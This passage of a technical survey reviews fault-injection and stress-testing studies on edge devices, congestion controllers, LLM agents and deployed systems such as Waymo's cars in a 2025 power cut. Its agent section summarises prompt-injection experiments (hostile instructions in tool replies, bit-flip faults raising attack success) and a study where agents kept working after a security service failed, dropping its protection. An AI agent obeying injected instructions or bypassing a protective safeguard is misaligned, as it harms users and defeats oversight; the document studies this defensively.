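The experiment cannot show whether the loads interact. Adding memory, Bluetooth and disk activity to a 75% CPU load lengthened the average by 30 milliseconds, but Swami tested memory and radio load separately only on the GPU. Any one of the three additions, or several together, could account for the increase. Testing every on/off combination of the four loads would take 16 conditions. With 5,000 inferences per condition at ten a second, as in the original experiment, this would take a little over two hours.

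## Fault injection in edge devices and learned network controllers

Swami put a working device under load and timed its answers. Fault injection extends this approach by deliberately introducing errors, delays or failures into a running system and observing the response. In *From Sensors to Silicon*, Darvishi (2026) injected faults into the sensor, input data, network link, circuits and processors of one device, separately and together.

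The device is a development board that combines ordinary processors with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. It ran three vision networks, two that classify pictures and one that labels every pixel. Darvishi mainly aimed to build a program that monitors the device, diagnoses faults and repairs them. Most of the scores therefore measure diagnosis and repair, not how much accuracy the vision networks lost.

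### Five disturbance classes and 32 states

Darvishi sorts the disturbances into five classes:

- sensor degradation: noise, bias, lost samples or timing errors in the camera's signal
- data shift: unfamiliar or corrupted inputs, replayed from a file so that the camera itself stays healthy
- cyber anomaly: bursts of traffic, late or lost messages, or disturbances to the software
- hardware fault: corrupted data or settings in the circuits that run the network
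- resource stress: heavy processor load, competition for memory, altered clock speeds or heat

Each of the five classes is either present or absent, which gives 2⁵ = 32 states: normal operation, five states with one active class, and 26 with two or more. Every active class has a severity between 0 and 1. The tests cover all 31 disturbed states at a reference severity. For the ten states with two active classes, they also include equal and unequal severities, and simultaneous and staggered starts.

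The cyber class contains no adversarial inputs, meaning images an attacker has chosen to fool the networks, and Darvishi describes its disturbances as benign. Because packet loss has no class of its own, the results cannot isolate its effect. The paper lists packet loss under cyber anomalies when describing the experiments, but classifies a deliberately degraded link as resource stress in its system model.

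Darvishi defines interaction by the two-way formula given earlier, whose null model assumes that losses add. The formula is meant to apply to any measured quantity, such as latency or accuracy. If an inference took 13 milliseconds normally, 20 under heavy load, 15 with a hardware fault and 30 with both, the interaction would be 8 milliseconds. Darvishi introduces the formula to interpret the combined experiments but reports no values for it in the results. The diagnostic program has separate pairwise terms, which help it choose between explanations and do not measure harm to the device.

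### Diagnosis with one to five causes

A diagnosis counts as exact only if the program names every active cause and no others. The predictions below multiply success rates, using the average score for a single cause.

| Active causes | Exact diagnosis (%) | Prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7 | |
| 1 | 97.0 | |
| 2 | 94.1 | 94.4 |
| 3 | 89.2 | 91.8 |
| 4 | 83.1 | 89.3 |
| 5 | 76.4 | 86.9 |

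The program performs almost as predicted with pairs of causes, but 10.5 points worse than predicted with five. Adding the losses instead gives nearly the same predictions. Overlapping symptoms are a likely reason for the gap, since a hardware fault and heavy load can both slow the device and change its power use. The comparison is only approximate, because the pairs were tested at more severity levels than the larger combinations.

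The program scored lower on sensor degradation with data shift (91.8%) than on cyber anomalies with hardware faults (96.4%). Sensor degradation and data shift both make the network less confident. Darvishi calls the pair scores "provisional".

The full program, which judges the causes jointly, scored 94.1% on pairs of causes and 86.5% on combinations of three or more. A version that decided separately whether each cause was present scored 89.2% and 75.7%. The full program scored 85.9% on combinations absent from its training, compared with 91.8% in the ordinary test. Its score fell to 78.9% when it lost three of the six groups of measurements it relies on.

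Staggered starts made little difference. The program scored 94.8% on pairs that began together, 94.2% on moderately staggered pairs and 93.1% on those with the longest delays. Reliably distinguishing 94.8% from 93.1% would take about 3,100 independent runs per group, and Darvishi does not report the number of runs. Darvishi also does not report separate results for equal and unequal severities.

### Recovery and energy

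After a diagnosis, the controller can switch to another sensor, change the model or its precision, adjust the clock speed, reset the circuits or move the work to a server. It then checks whether the device is back within its limits. Without this check, the share of false recoveries rose from 1.1% to 7.4%.

Darvishi reports that the controller acted in 86.8% of episodes and that 92.4% of those episodes ended in recovery, which implies recovery in about 80% of all episodes. But the breakdown of outcomes gives 87.4%, which is more than the share of episodes in which the controller acted. The same multiplication reproduces the totals for both simpler controllers to within a tenth of a point. The figures for undoing failed repairs also conflict, because the controller had to undo a repair in 4.6% of its attempts, yet 7.6% of all episodes reportedly recovered afterwards. Until Darvishi resolves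 these conflicts, 80% is the safer figure for overall recovery.

None of these rates separates single causes from combinations. The closest is a recovery rate of 86.7% on combinations absent from training, but it mixes the effect of combining causes with the effect of novelty.

A correct diagnosis may also be of little use when one disturbance prevents the repair of another. Moving work to a server can bypass a hardware fault, but only if the network link works. Cyber anomalies combined with hardware faults were the easiest pair to diagnose, but they could still be among the hardest to repair. Measuring recovery rates for each pair would test this.

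Energy is the weakest part of the evaluation. The test bench has an external power meter, and the abstract lists energy per correct inference as a measure, but the results report energy use only for normal operation. An inference used 64.0 mJ without the monitoring program and 66.6 mJ with it.

| Result | Single causes | Combined causes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact diagnosis | 97.0% | 94.1% for two, 76.4% for five | test runs, pair scores provisional |
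| Recovery | no separate figure | 86.7% for new combinations | test runs, overall totals inconsistent |
| Energy under disturbance | none | none | plan only |
| Interaction | not applicable | none | formula only |

The normal figures still allow a rough estimate of the energy needed to move the work to a server. An inference that uses 64.0 mJ in 12.8 milliseconds draws 5 watts. Moving the work took a median of 964 milliseconds, so at the same power it would use about 4.8 joules, as much as 75 inferences. A board that drew 5 watts continuously would also empty the example camera's battery in about 22 minutes, so its results are a poor guide to devices that must last for months.

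### Learned congestion controllers under two kinds of attack

Learned systems also run inside networks. AdvNet, described earlier, searched for conditions that make conventional congestion controllers perform badly. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) extended such tests to two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy. Its attacker is also a learned program, which monitors the controller and reacts while it runs.

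In the first kind of test, the attacker falsifies one of the controller's inputs, the minimum round-trip time. This is the shortest observed time between sending a message and receiving its acknowledgement, and controllers use it to judge how much of the current delay comes from queues. The attacker can shift the value by up to 5% or 50%. Chen and colleagues regard the test as diagnostic, since a real attacker would need access to the measuring software.

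In the second kind of attack, the measurements are genuine but the attacker varies the available bandwidth between 1 and 96 megabits per second. The study treats these changes as difficult conditions that could arise naturally, and it limits the average change to 48 megabits per second per step to keep them plausible. This limit is loose because the bandwidth could still swing between 24 and 72 megabits per second at every step.

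The score is utilisation, the share of available bandwidth that the controller uses. An attacker could lower it just by making the controller send data more slowly, which would also shorten the queues. Chen and colleagues therefore penalise the attacker when queueing delay falls below its normal level.

The table gives the loss of utilisation in percentage points. For the bandwidth tests, the baseline is random variation within the same limits.

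| Controller | False input, up to 50% | Bandwidth attack on this controller | Worst bandwidth attack on any controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 2.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Orca (learned) | 7.7 | 10.1 | 12.1 |
| Cubic | not tested | 7.7 | 18.8 |
| Vegas | 10.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Illinois | not tested | 15.1 | 18.4 |
| LP | not tested | 10.2 | 29.6 |
| BBR | 14.7 | not tested | not tested |

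With the input off by at most 5%, BBR lost 4.5 points and the other three each lost less than one. At 50%, both learned controllers lost less than both conventional ones. Vegas's 95th-percentile queueing delay fell by almost a third, so part of its loss may reflect the trade-off that the penalty was meant to exclude.

The last column makes the bandwidth results look clearer than they are. When each controller faced the attack designed for it, Cubic lost less than Orca, and LP lost about as much as Orca. The largest losses among conventional controllers came from attacks designed for other controllers. The trace designed for LP lowered its result by 10 points, while the trace designed for Canopy lowered it by 30, so the search aimed at LP had missed a much worse case. The searches aimed at Orca and Canopy may have missed worse cases too.

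Chen and colleagues found that the learned controllers Orca and Canopy changed the amount of data in transit far more sharply than the conventional controllers, and that this let them follow the bandwidth more closely. The team had first suspected that learned controllers cope better because they adjust more smoothly.

LP's failure shows how mild disturbances can add up. The bandwidth rose and fell repeatedly, and each fall left a few more messages in the queue. No single cycle pushed the average delay past LP's congestion threshold, but several in a row did, and LP abruptly cut its sending rate. A test with one cycle would have missed this failure. On the same trace, Orca used 93% of the bandwidth.

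Retraining Orca with some of the attacker's traces raised its utilisation on an adversarial trace from 85.5% to 91.7%. On ordinary simulated traces, utilisation rose by one percentage point, but queueing delay increased from 14 to 21 milliseconds, a considerable drawback for a video call.

No run combined a false input with an adverse bandwidth trace, so the study does not measure their interaction. The interaction could be large for BBR, which relies on the product of its estimates of bandwidth and minimum round-trip time. If both estimates were half their true values, the product would be a quarter of its true value. Adding the published losses would not reliably predict the combined result either, because the two kinds of test used different baseline traces. Orca's undisturbed utilisation was 81% in one and 96% in the other.

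### Jamming, a failed relay and a traffic surge

*EdgeAgentX-DT* (Ray, 2025) describes a simulated military radio network in which learned programs choose routes for messages while three problems overlap. A jammer starts at 50 seconds and blocks about 80% of messages within one kilometre. Traffic doubles for half a minute at 55 seconds, and an important relay fails at 60 seconds.

Ray compares conventional routing with two learned systems. The newer one trained in a simulated copy of the network, on artificial scenarios that included simultaneous problems.

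| System | Lowest throughput, share of normal | Later throughput | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional routing | below 40% | recovers after most of the surge | over 5 seconds |
| Earlier learned system | about 50% | about 70% at 80 seconds | about twice normal |
| Newer learned system | about 70% | about 90% at 70 seconds | about 30% above normal |

Delivery had recovered to 90% of normal while traffic was still twice the normal level, so the network was delivering at most 45% of what its users tried to send.

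To measure an interaction between the three stressors, Ray would have needed to test each one alone under the same conditions. There are separate results only for jamming, not for the failed relay or the surge, and they come from a different set-up. Ray writes that jamming cut the newer system's throughput by about 15% and raised delay by about 20%, but the plots show a throughput loss of a few per cent and a rise in delay from about 20 to 30 milliseconds, or 50%. Some of the combined loss could be due to interaction, or the relay and the surge could account for all of it separately.

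Running the same simulation eight times, once for each on-off combination of the three problems, would distinguish between these explanations. The staggered start could also have helped, since the jammer acts alone for the first five seconds. But the figure described in the text as throughput over time for this case shows learning curves instead.

Ray calls the case study qualitative and one of the learning curves "hypothetical", so the case is a useful example of a staggered scenario but weak evidence about how well either learned system performs. A version trained without the artificial scenarios reportedly struggled when jamming and a relay failure occurred together. This would support training on combinations, but Ray gives no figures for it.

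### Sensor faults in forecasting

Many controllers act on forecasts of sensor readings, so a sensor fault can affect their decisions even when the network and the processor work normally. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) introduces SensorFault-Bench, which tests forecasting models in eight scenarios. These cover faults in the values and timing of readings, as well as missing readings.

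The benchmark separately reports a model's error on clean data, the increase caused by a fault, and the error during the fault. Models can rank differently on these measures. If a fault raises one model's error from 10 to 14 and another's from 13 to 15, the second degrades less, but the first is still more accurate during the fault.

The benchmark's overview mentions no scenario that combines faults, and all eight scenarios share one severity axis. With only one axis, a test could not combine faults at different severities, such as a mild timing fault with severe missing data. The results are therefore best treated as evidence about single stressors.

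The three kinds of fault would be worth testing together because their errors can add or cancel. Suppose the temperature rises by one degree an hour and the forecaster reuses the last reading during a two-hour outage. By the end, that reading is two degrees too low. A sensor that reads two degrees high would cancel this error, while one that reads two degrees low would increase it to four degrees.

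SensorFault-Bench also keeps some faults out of the scored set to test whether an improvement carries over to them. A benchmark for combined stressors could do the same with whole combinations, as Darvishi did.

### Joint targets for 6G security

Researchers have begun to propose targets that a system must meet together. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hussain, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 studies on protecting machines, such as vehicles and industrial robots, that will depend on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. An attacker can cause physical harm in these systems just by delaying or dropping a message.

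One of Hussain and colleagues' research goals is a detector that limits the effects of attacks, drift and delay together. It should catch at least 95% of attacks even when the attacker alters the inputs within an agreed limit, and answer within one millisecond 99% of the time. It should also recognise drift in data from two network operators. The researchers found no such detector in the studies they reviewed.

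Meeting the targets jointly is harder than meeting each one separately. Randomised smoothing runs a detector on many noisy copies of each input. If each run took 10 microseconds, at most 100 copies would fit in a millisecond, which would limit the certified radius to about 1.5σ, as calculated earlier. Darvishi's program, which does a different task, naming causes, takes 44 to 48 milliseconds per diagnosis.

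Testing the parts separately can also hide missed deadlines. Suppose collecting data, detecting an attack and responding each take 0.3 milliseconds, but 2 milliseconds in a random 0.9% of cases. Each stage's 99th percentile is 0.3 milliseconds, and the three add up to 0.9. But at least one stage is slow in 2.7% of cases, so the 99th percentile of the whole process is 2.6 milliseconds. Engineers can avoid this error by timing the whole process, or by adding the stages' 99.67th percentiles, which gives a safe limit even if the slow cases never coincide.

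The 6G target does not include an energy limit. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026), another survey, lists defences suited to devices with limited resources as one open problem and adversarial training for moving devices and changing radio channels as another. Both surveys set out research goals but give no evidence of how a system performs under the combined conditions.

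### The study nearest to all four stressors

The table compares studies that come close to the full combination of adversarial inputs, drift, packet loss and an energy limit.

| Study | Adversarial search | Drift | Packet loss or delay | Energy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OODRobustBench* | yes | yes | no | no |
| Wang and colleagues, on vehicles | yes | no | delay for the attacker only | no |
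| Kaczmarek | yes | no | no | energy measurement, no cap |
| Sawada and Kasahara | no | yes | late movements of the arm | no |
| Ray | no | no | yes | no |
| Darvishi | no | yes | yes | resource stress, no cap |

Darvishi's experiment comes closest to testing these stresses in combination. It combines data shift, network disturbances, resource stress, and sensor and hardware faults on physical hardware. Its test bench already has a network emulator, a power meter and a way to replay altered images.

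Darvishi's experiment has no attacker who searches for harmful inputs and recomputes them for each disturbed state, no fixed energy budget that can run out, and no separate setting for packet loss. Even for the stressors it combines, Darvishi does not report how often the vision networks gave correct and timely answers under each disturbance alone and in combination. Without those scores, the experiment shows how well a program can identify simultaneous faults, but not whether the faults make each other worse.

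## Fault injection in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model does a task by calling software tools, such as a flight search or a calendar, and reading each reply before it chooses the next step. All four stressors have counterparts for these agents, even though most run in data centres and have no battery. The examples below are for an agent that has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris.

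| Stressor | Counterpart for an agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | hostile instructions in text that the agent reads, known as prompt injection | a web page tells the agent to book a different flight |
| Drift | reworded requests, changed data formats | the airline renames the "price" field "fare" |
| Packet loss | timeouts, missing or partial replies | the booking request gets no answer |
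| Energy limit | caps on calls, cost or tokens, the pieces of words that providers bill for | the agent may make only 12 calls |

Agents can often notice a failure and try again, which a camera that sends each report once cannot do. Retrying repairs many faults, but it uses up the budget.

### Reworded requests and failing tools in ReliabilityBench

Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, varied the wording of requests and the rate of tool faults in one grid. The benchmark's central quantity is a reliability surface,

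$$R(k,\varepsilon,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ runs of task } \tau \text{ succeed})\mid\varepsilon,\lambda\bigr].$$

An agent that succeeds in 90% of single runs scores 81% at k = 2, where both runs must succeed, if the runs are independent. The parameter ε sets how heavily the request is reworded. At ε = 0.1, the request contains synonyms, new date formats and reordered conditions, and ε = 0.2 adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and mid-task corrections. The parameter λ sets the fault level. At λ = 0.2, 15–20% of tool calls time out, hit a rate limit, or return partial, outdated or reformatted data.

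The grid has three levels of rewording and two fault levels, 0 and 0.2. Two agent designs attempted 20 tasks twice in each condition, which makes 480 episodes per model. Two models and another 320 episodes on separate fault types bring the total to 1,280.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the strongest rewording. These figures correspond to 155 and 141 successes in 160 runs, so each pools runs with and without faults. The score with both stressors at their highest, 84.0%, appears only in a figure caption. Gupta does not tabulate the other cells or calculate an interaction, although the grid contains all four conditions needed for one.

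A rough estimate from the pooled figures is a harmful interaction of at least 2 points, if 84.0% is the single-run success rate for reworded requests with faults. The rate without faults would then be about 92%, so faults would lower success by 8 points with reworded requests but by at most 6 with the original wording, where only five of 160 runs failed. However, the caption defines 84.0% as the rate at which both repeats succeed, a stricter measure that is consistent with no interaction. The figure is also doubtful because no whole number of successes gives 84.0% in a cell of 80 runs or 40 pairs. Even with a complete table, the margin of error on the interaction would be about ±11 points.

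The results for the two agent designs are no firmer. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion also reviews its own failures. ReAct's score fell from 97.5% with the original wording to 90.0% with the strongest rewording, and Reflexion's fell from 96.3% to 86.3%. The gap between the two designs under that rewording is three runs in 80. Gupta also reports that faults lowered ReAct's score by 7.5 points and Reflexion's by 10.0, and suggests that self-reflection may amplify faults. Those losses are identical to the losses from rewording, so one pair of figures may be a mislabelled copy of the other.

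Gupta also tested three types of fault separately and a mixture of faults. Success was 98.75% with timeouts, 97.5% with partial replies, 93.75% with request limits and 96.25% with the mixture. Gupta suggests that variety may help agents adapt. However, the mixture divides the same fault rate among several types, and its score is close to 96.7%, the average of the other three.

The benchmark is well designed, but its first trial was small. It used 20 tasks and two repeats, nobody searched for the most harmful wording, and no condition limited the agent's calls or cost. The two models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now several generations old.

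### Permanent faults in tools

Most of the faults in ReliabilityBench clear on a retry. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that persistent faults do far more damage. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common interface between agents and tools. The researchers collected 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools, used a language model to classify the failures, and injected faults in the same proportions.

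Each fault follows one of three schedules. A permanent fault recurs on every later call it applies to, a transient fault affects a single call, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. In the collected reports, 91% of the failures were permanent, 8% intermittent and under 1% transient. Developers are more likely to report faults that persist, so Iannillo and colleagues treat this mixture as a stress test rather than an estimate of everyday conditions.

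Two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, attempted 25 tasks in three agent programs, with three repeats. Another language model scored the runs. Faults cut the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a drop of 60%. Unfinished runs counted as zero, but scores still fell 57% among runs that finished both with and without faults.

With faults injected, the larger model kept no larger share of its score than the smaller one. This is weak evidence that size makes no difference, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.39 to +0.37. The larger model also finished fewer of its runs when faults were injected (91.1% against 95.6%), but about half of that gap existed without faults. Nearly all of its unfinished runs hit the 50-minute time limit. Larger models usually take longer per step on the same hardware, so a faster computer might narrow the gap.

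Runs had about four faults on average, sometimes of different types, but the experiment has no separate scores for one type alone and for two together. It also excluded attackers and kept the time and step limits fixed, so it cannot show how faults interact with hostile input or with those limits. Only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent, so the results provide little evidence about such faults.

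### Faults without an error message

A timeout signals an error, but a list with half its entries missing can look complete to an agent. In *AgentCheck* (2026), which injects one selected fault at a time, agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 cases with tool-execution faults, but only 4.2 to 5.2 with data-quality faults.

*OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested visible faults, silent faults and a mixture of the two. A language model simulated the tools in 382 professional tasks and by default produced two fault events per task. Nine models completed 67.5% of the tasks when there were no faults, 62.6% with visible faults, 53.4% with silent faults and 54.4% with a roughly even mixture.

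Hu and colleagues conclude that silent faults are harder than the mixture. This is true on average, but five of the nine models did worse with the mixture. If each fault event did half the damage of two of its kind, the mixture would score 58.0%. The measured result is 3.6 points worse than this additive prediction. The gap may reflect a harmful interaction, but the prediction fails if the first fault does more damage than the second. Runs with a single fault of each kind would settle this. The test did not include hostile instructions or budgets.

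### Lost and damaged messages between agents

In a multi-agent system, several agents divide up a task and send each other messages. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, injected faults into these messages in 100 tasks, using three models and three ways of connecting the agents. Of 15,882 runs that received a fault, 80.2% failed. The failures include runs that would have failed anyway and some that gave a correct answer without the required evidence.

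A failure is silent if the system continues after the fault with no immediate sign of trouble and then fails. Among 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing and 26.3% when its meaning had changed, but zero when the message carrying the final evidence never arrived or missed its deadline. A monitor that counts undelivered messages would therefore miss the faults whose failures are most often silent.

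How the agents were connected mattered more than which model they used. Systems with a second route for the evidence succeeded in 53.0% of runs with faults, compared with about 3% for the two designs with a single route. This advantage is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the second route carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. The advantage disappeared when the fault was injected before the routes split.

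Each run in the main experiment had one type of fault at one point, with no hostile input and no varying budget. A smaller experiment repeated the fault during recovery. In the single-route design, a safeguard that checked the evidence and requested it again rescued all 18 runs when only the first message was corrupted, but none when the replacement messages were corrupted too. This experiment repeated one stressor rather than combining several, but the result is a clear reason to test a recovery mechanism while the fault is still active.

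### Hostile instructions combined with other faults

The closest evidence on how hostile instructions might combine with ordinary tool faults comes from experiments in 2026 that crossed such instructions with hardware faults and with limits on the number of steps.

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one randomly chosen model weight, an error that the simplest memory protection cannot correct. They then ran the damaged models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some tool replies contain hostile instructions. A prompt injection can succeed only when such instructions are present, so the change in its success rate directly measures the interaction between the hardware fault and the hostile input.

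| Model | Attack success, intact model (%) | Attack success, random faults (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3 | 49.7 |

On average, the faults made almost no difference. The comparison includes only pairs of runs in which the agent completed its ordinary task correctly, so it leaves out cases where the fault disabled the agent.

Individual faults differ widely from the average in their effect. Rubey and colleagues picked one fault that had let an attack through and replayed it on every AgentDojo case. Attack success rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tasks involving the messaging service Slack. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks rose slightly, from 56% to 58%, so a functional test would not have caught the problem. Because they chose this fault for its effect, the result shows that such faults exist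 but not how common they are.

A step limit can protect an agent by accident. If the hostile text is in the fifth tool's reply and the agent stops after three, the agent never reads it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) found that a limit of seven steps added no new risk from text at the fourth and fifth tools, but cautions that its tasks were short and longer ones might give different results. The study does not count one model's 0% attack rate as resistance, because the rate was partly due to how the model used the tools. Testers should therefore record whether the agent read the hostile text.

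Faults can also remove a defence. In *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), when a service that protects sensitive operations failed, agents sometimes carried on without it. When the service's first three calls failed, the model Qwen Plus continued without protection in 11 of 36 runs, each time after the first failure. Agents still completed the task in 78% of the cases where they dropped the protection, so a test of task success would have missed most of these cases. An attacker could wait for such an outage and exploit it, but the experiment measured only the loss of protection. Testing the attack would require the outage and the hostile input in the same run.

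In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) optimised misleading user messages and tool replies against one model, then used the same noise generator on 24 models. On one set of customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 81% normally, 72% with noisy users and 61% with noisy tools. The main results do not include both kinds of noise together. Adding the two losses predicts a score of 52% for that condition, and multiplying the fractions of the normal score that remain under each predicts 54%. A new search against each model could find noise that lowers its score further.

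### How retries exhaust a budget

Suppose a task needs ten successful tool calls, each attempt fails independently with probability $q$, and the agent retries until it succeeds. With a budget of 12 calls it can afford two failures, so it finishes with probability

$$P=\sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{12}{j}q^{j}(1-q)^{12-j}.$$

| Fault rate | No limit on calls | At most 12 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
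| 5% | 100% | 98% |
| 20% | 100% | 56% |

The agent passes a test with a 20% fault rate and unlimited calls, and it passes a test with a limited call budget and working tools. When the same fault rate and budget are combined, it fails 44% of the time. These failures are emergent, and neither the additive nor the multiplicative null model predicts any of them. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a 2026 survey by the monitoring company Datadog as evidence that a 5% fault rate is realistic for calls to the language model itself.

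Token budgets can run out faster than call budgets because agents usually reread the history of the task before each step. If every attempt adds 1,000 tokens to that history, the model reads a total of 55,000 tokens over ten attempts and 91,000 over 13, so 30% more calls use 65% more tokens. Failed attempts also stay in the history, where they can mislead the model and make the next attempt more likely to fail. *Why Retrying Fails* models this effect.

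Retries can multiply when several layers of software each retry a failed request. If the network library, the tool and the agent each try three times, one permanent fault causes 3³ = 27 requests, while a counter in the agent records three. *Token Budgets* (2026) describes a related failure in which a model produced badly formed tool calls and the framework's internal retries ran out before the agent's step limit could take effect. None of the ten runs finished. A cap that counts every request to the model, including failed ones, also covers the framework's internal retries.

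The agent's strategy also affects how many faults it meets. In the experiments by Iannillo and colleagues, the program that usually switched to another tool after a failure met an average of 8.6 faults per run, while the two programs that more often stopped calling tools averaged about two faults. Persistence would probably help against transient faults, but most faults in these experiments were permanent. In *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), which limits agents' budgets, agents that repaired their calls recovered from about half of the timeouts and made more calls, but did not complete more tasks overall.

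Delays can use up a time budget too. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, delayed one model call by one second in ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together. Runs took 48 seconds longer on average, though the median increase was 14 seconds. A few very long runs probably account for much of the average increase, and ChatDev's running time may vary a lot even without a fault. Comparing two batches of undisturbed runs would show how much of the increase is due to chance.

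Giving up after a timeout is also risky, because the agent cannot tell whether the tool never received the request or acted on it but its reply never arrived. A retry might book the same flight twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents that simply retried often repeated actions that had already succeeded, especially at higher fault rates. Checking whether the action succeeded before retrying prevents most duplicates, but each check requires another call.

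Many services offer an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and avoid acting on it twice. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse the right key after a timeout when the tool's description also contains a second key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the description called the second key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The wording was not hostile and would do no harm if every call succeeded, because the agent would have nothing to retry.

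## Evidence from deployed systems and failure records

Failure records from deployed systems show which stressors occur together in practice, whereas in experiments someone chooses the combination. The most systematic records cover conventional software, where most failures require only one or two conditions. Records for learned systems are much sparser. The case with the fullest public account is the stalling of Waymo's driverless taxis during a San Francisco power cut, which involved several conditions with a single cause.

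### How many conditions trigger a software failure

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) counts the conditions needed to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two. The paper analyses 329 error reports from a large distributed data system that NASA was developing, and compares them with earlier studies of other software. The table gives results from some of those studies, with the web server breakdown taken from LogiGear Magazine.

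| Software | Failures studied | Conditions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls | at most two in 97%, never more than four |
| Apache web server | bug reports | one in about 40%, at most two in about 70%, at most three in almost 90%, never more than six |
| Operating-system functions | errors in 15 commercial systems | one in over 80% |
| Planner on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft | bugs of four types | testing all pairs found over 80% of two types and about half of the other two |

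No failure in the NASA data system needed more than six conditions to trigger it. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a summary by the US standards institute NIST, reports a maximum of four to six conditions in each of six studies, one of which used errors planted by researchers. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this limit on the number of conditions the interaction rule. The rule is the main argument for covering arrays.

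The rule also shows how much testing one condition at a time can miss, though people usually cite it as reassurance. About 60% of the web server's failures occurred only when at least two conditions were combined.

The share of medical device failures that needed at most two conditions may be lower than 97%. Only 109 of the 342 recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions, and failures with many conditions are probably harder to describe. If all the other 233 had needed three or more, the share would be 31%. That assumption is extreme but consistent with the records.

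Kuhn and colleagues' data did not support their expectation that failures in finished products would need rarer combinations than failures during development. They had expected this because testing should already have removed the easy ones. Some famous failures also had simple causes. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's, which made a number conversion in its software fail. This resembles drift, since the software received data outside the range it had handled on Ariane 4. On the warship USS Yorktown, a single zero in a database field crashed the network and disabled the ship.

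The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft is a counterexample, because its software locked up only after a complex series of events. Counting the conditions behind a failure ignores their order, and Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing combinations of values may work less well for software that depends on event sequences. AdvNet found a kernel bug of this type, which appeared only when a high delay was followed by a sudden drop.

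### Why learned models may not follow the rule

A conventional program can contain a faulty branch that runs only when, say, altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. That fault depends on just those two inputs. A learned model adds up contributions from thousands of inputs, so its failures may have no short list of triggers.

Suppose a picture has a safety margin of 1.1 and six changes each use up 0.2 of it. Any five use 1.0 and leave the answer correct, but all six cause an error, so the count by Kuhn and colleagues' method is six. If the changes are twice as strong, any three cause an error and the count falls to three. The count therefore depends on severity as well as on the fault. Adversarial perturbations are an extreme case, because an attack with a limit of 8/255 typically changes most of the 3,072 colour values in a small picture, and almost any one of those changes would be harmless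 alone.

Tests of combined stressors on learned models give mixed results. Arif and colleagues predicted the effect of three or four image changes fairly well from single changes and pairs, as the interaction rule would suggest. In Sawada and Kasahara's robot tests, however, one controller had 39 emergent failures under six mild stressors. Each failure could have required anywhere from two stressors to all six, and some could have happened by chance.

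Finding out would take fairly few extra runs. Six stressors have 64 on-off combinations, and the experiment already covered eight: none, each one alone, and all six. Running the other 56 for each of the 39 configurations would take 2,184 runs, about a quarter of the stressed runs each controller had already made.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described the events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the company's two state regulators. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) added records from the city's transport and emergency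 services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 PM | Some traffic lights are already dark. Waymo reports no notable problems in the first hours. |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic. |
| about 3 PM | Power fails at Waymo's own facilities, and the company starts recalling cars. |
| about 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down. |
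| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes. |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6 to 8 PM | The city receives more reports of problem vehicles than at any other time that day. |

During San Francisco's December power outage, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 PM and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car resumed driving by itself. City officials said people had to move more than 60 cars by hand (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

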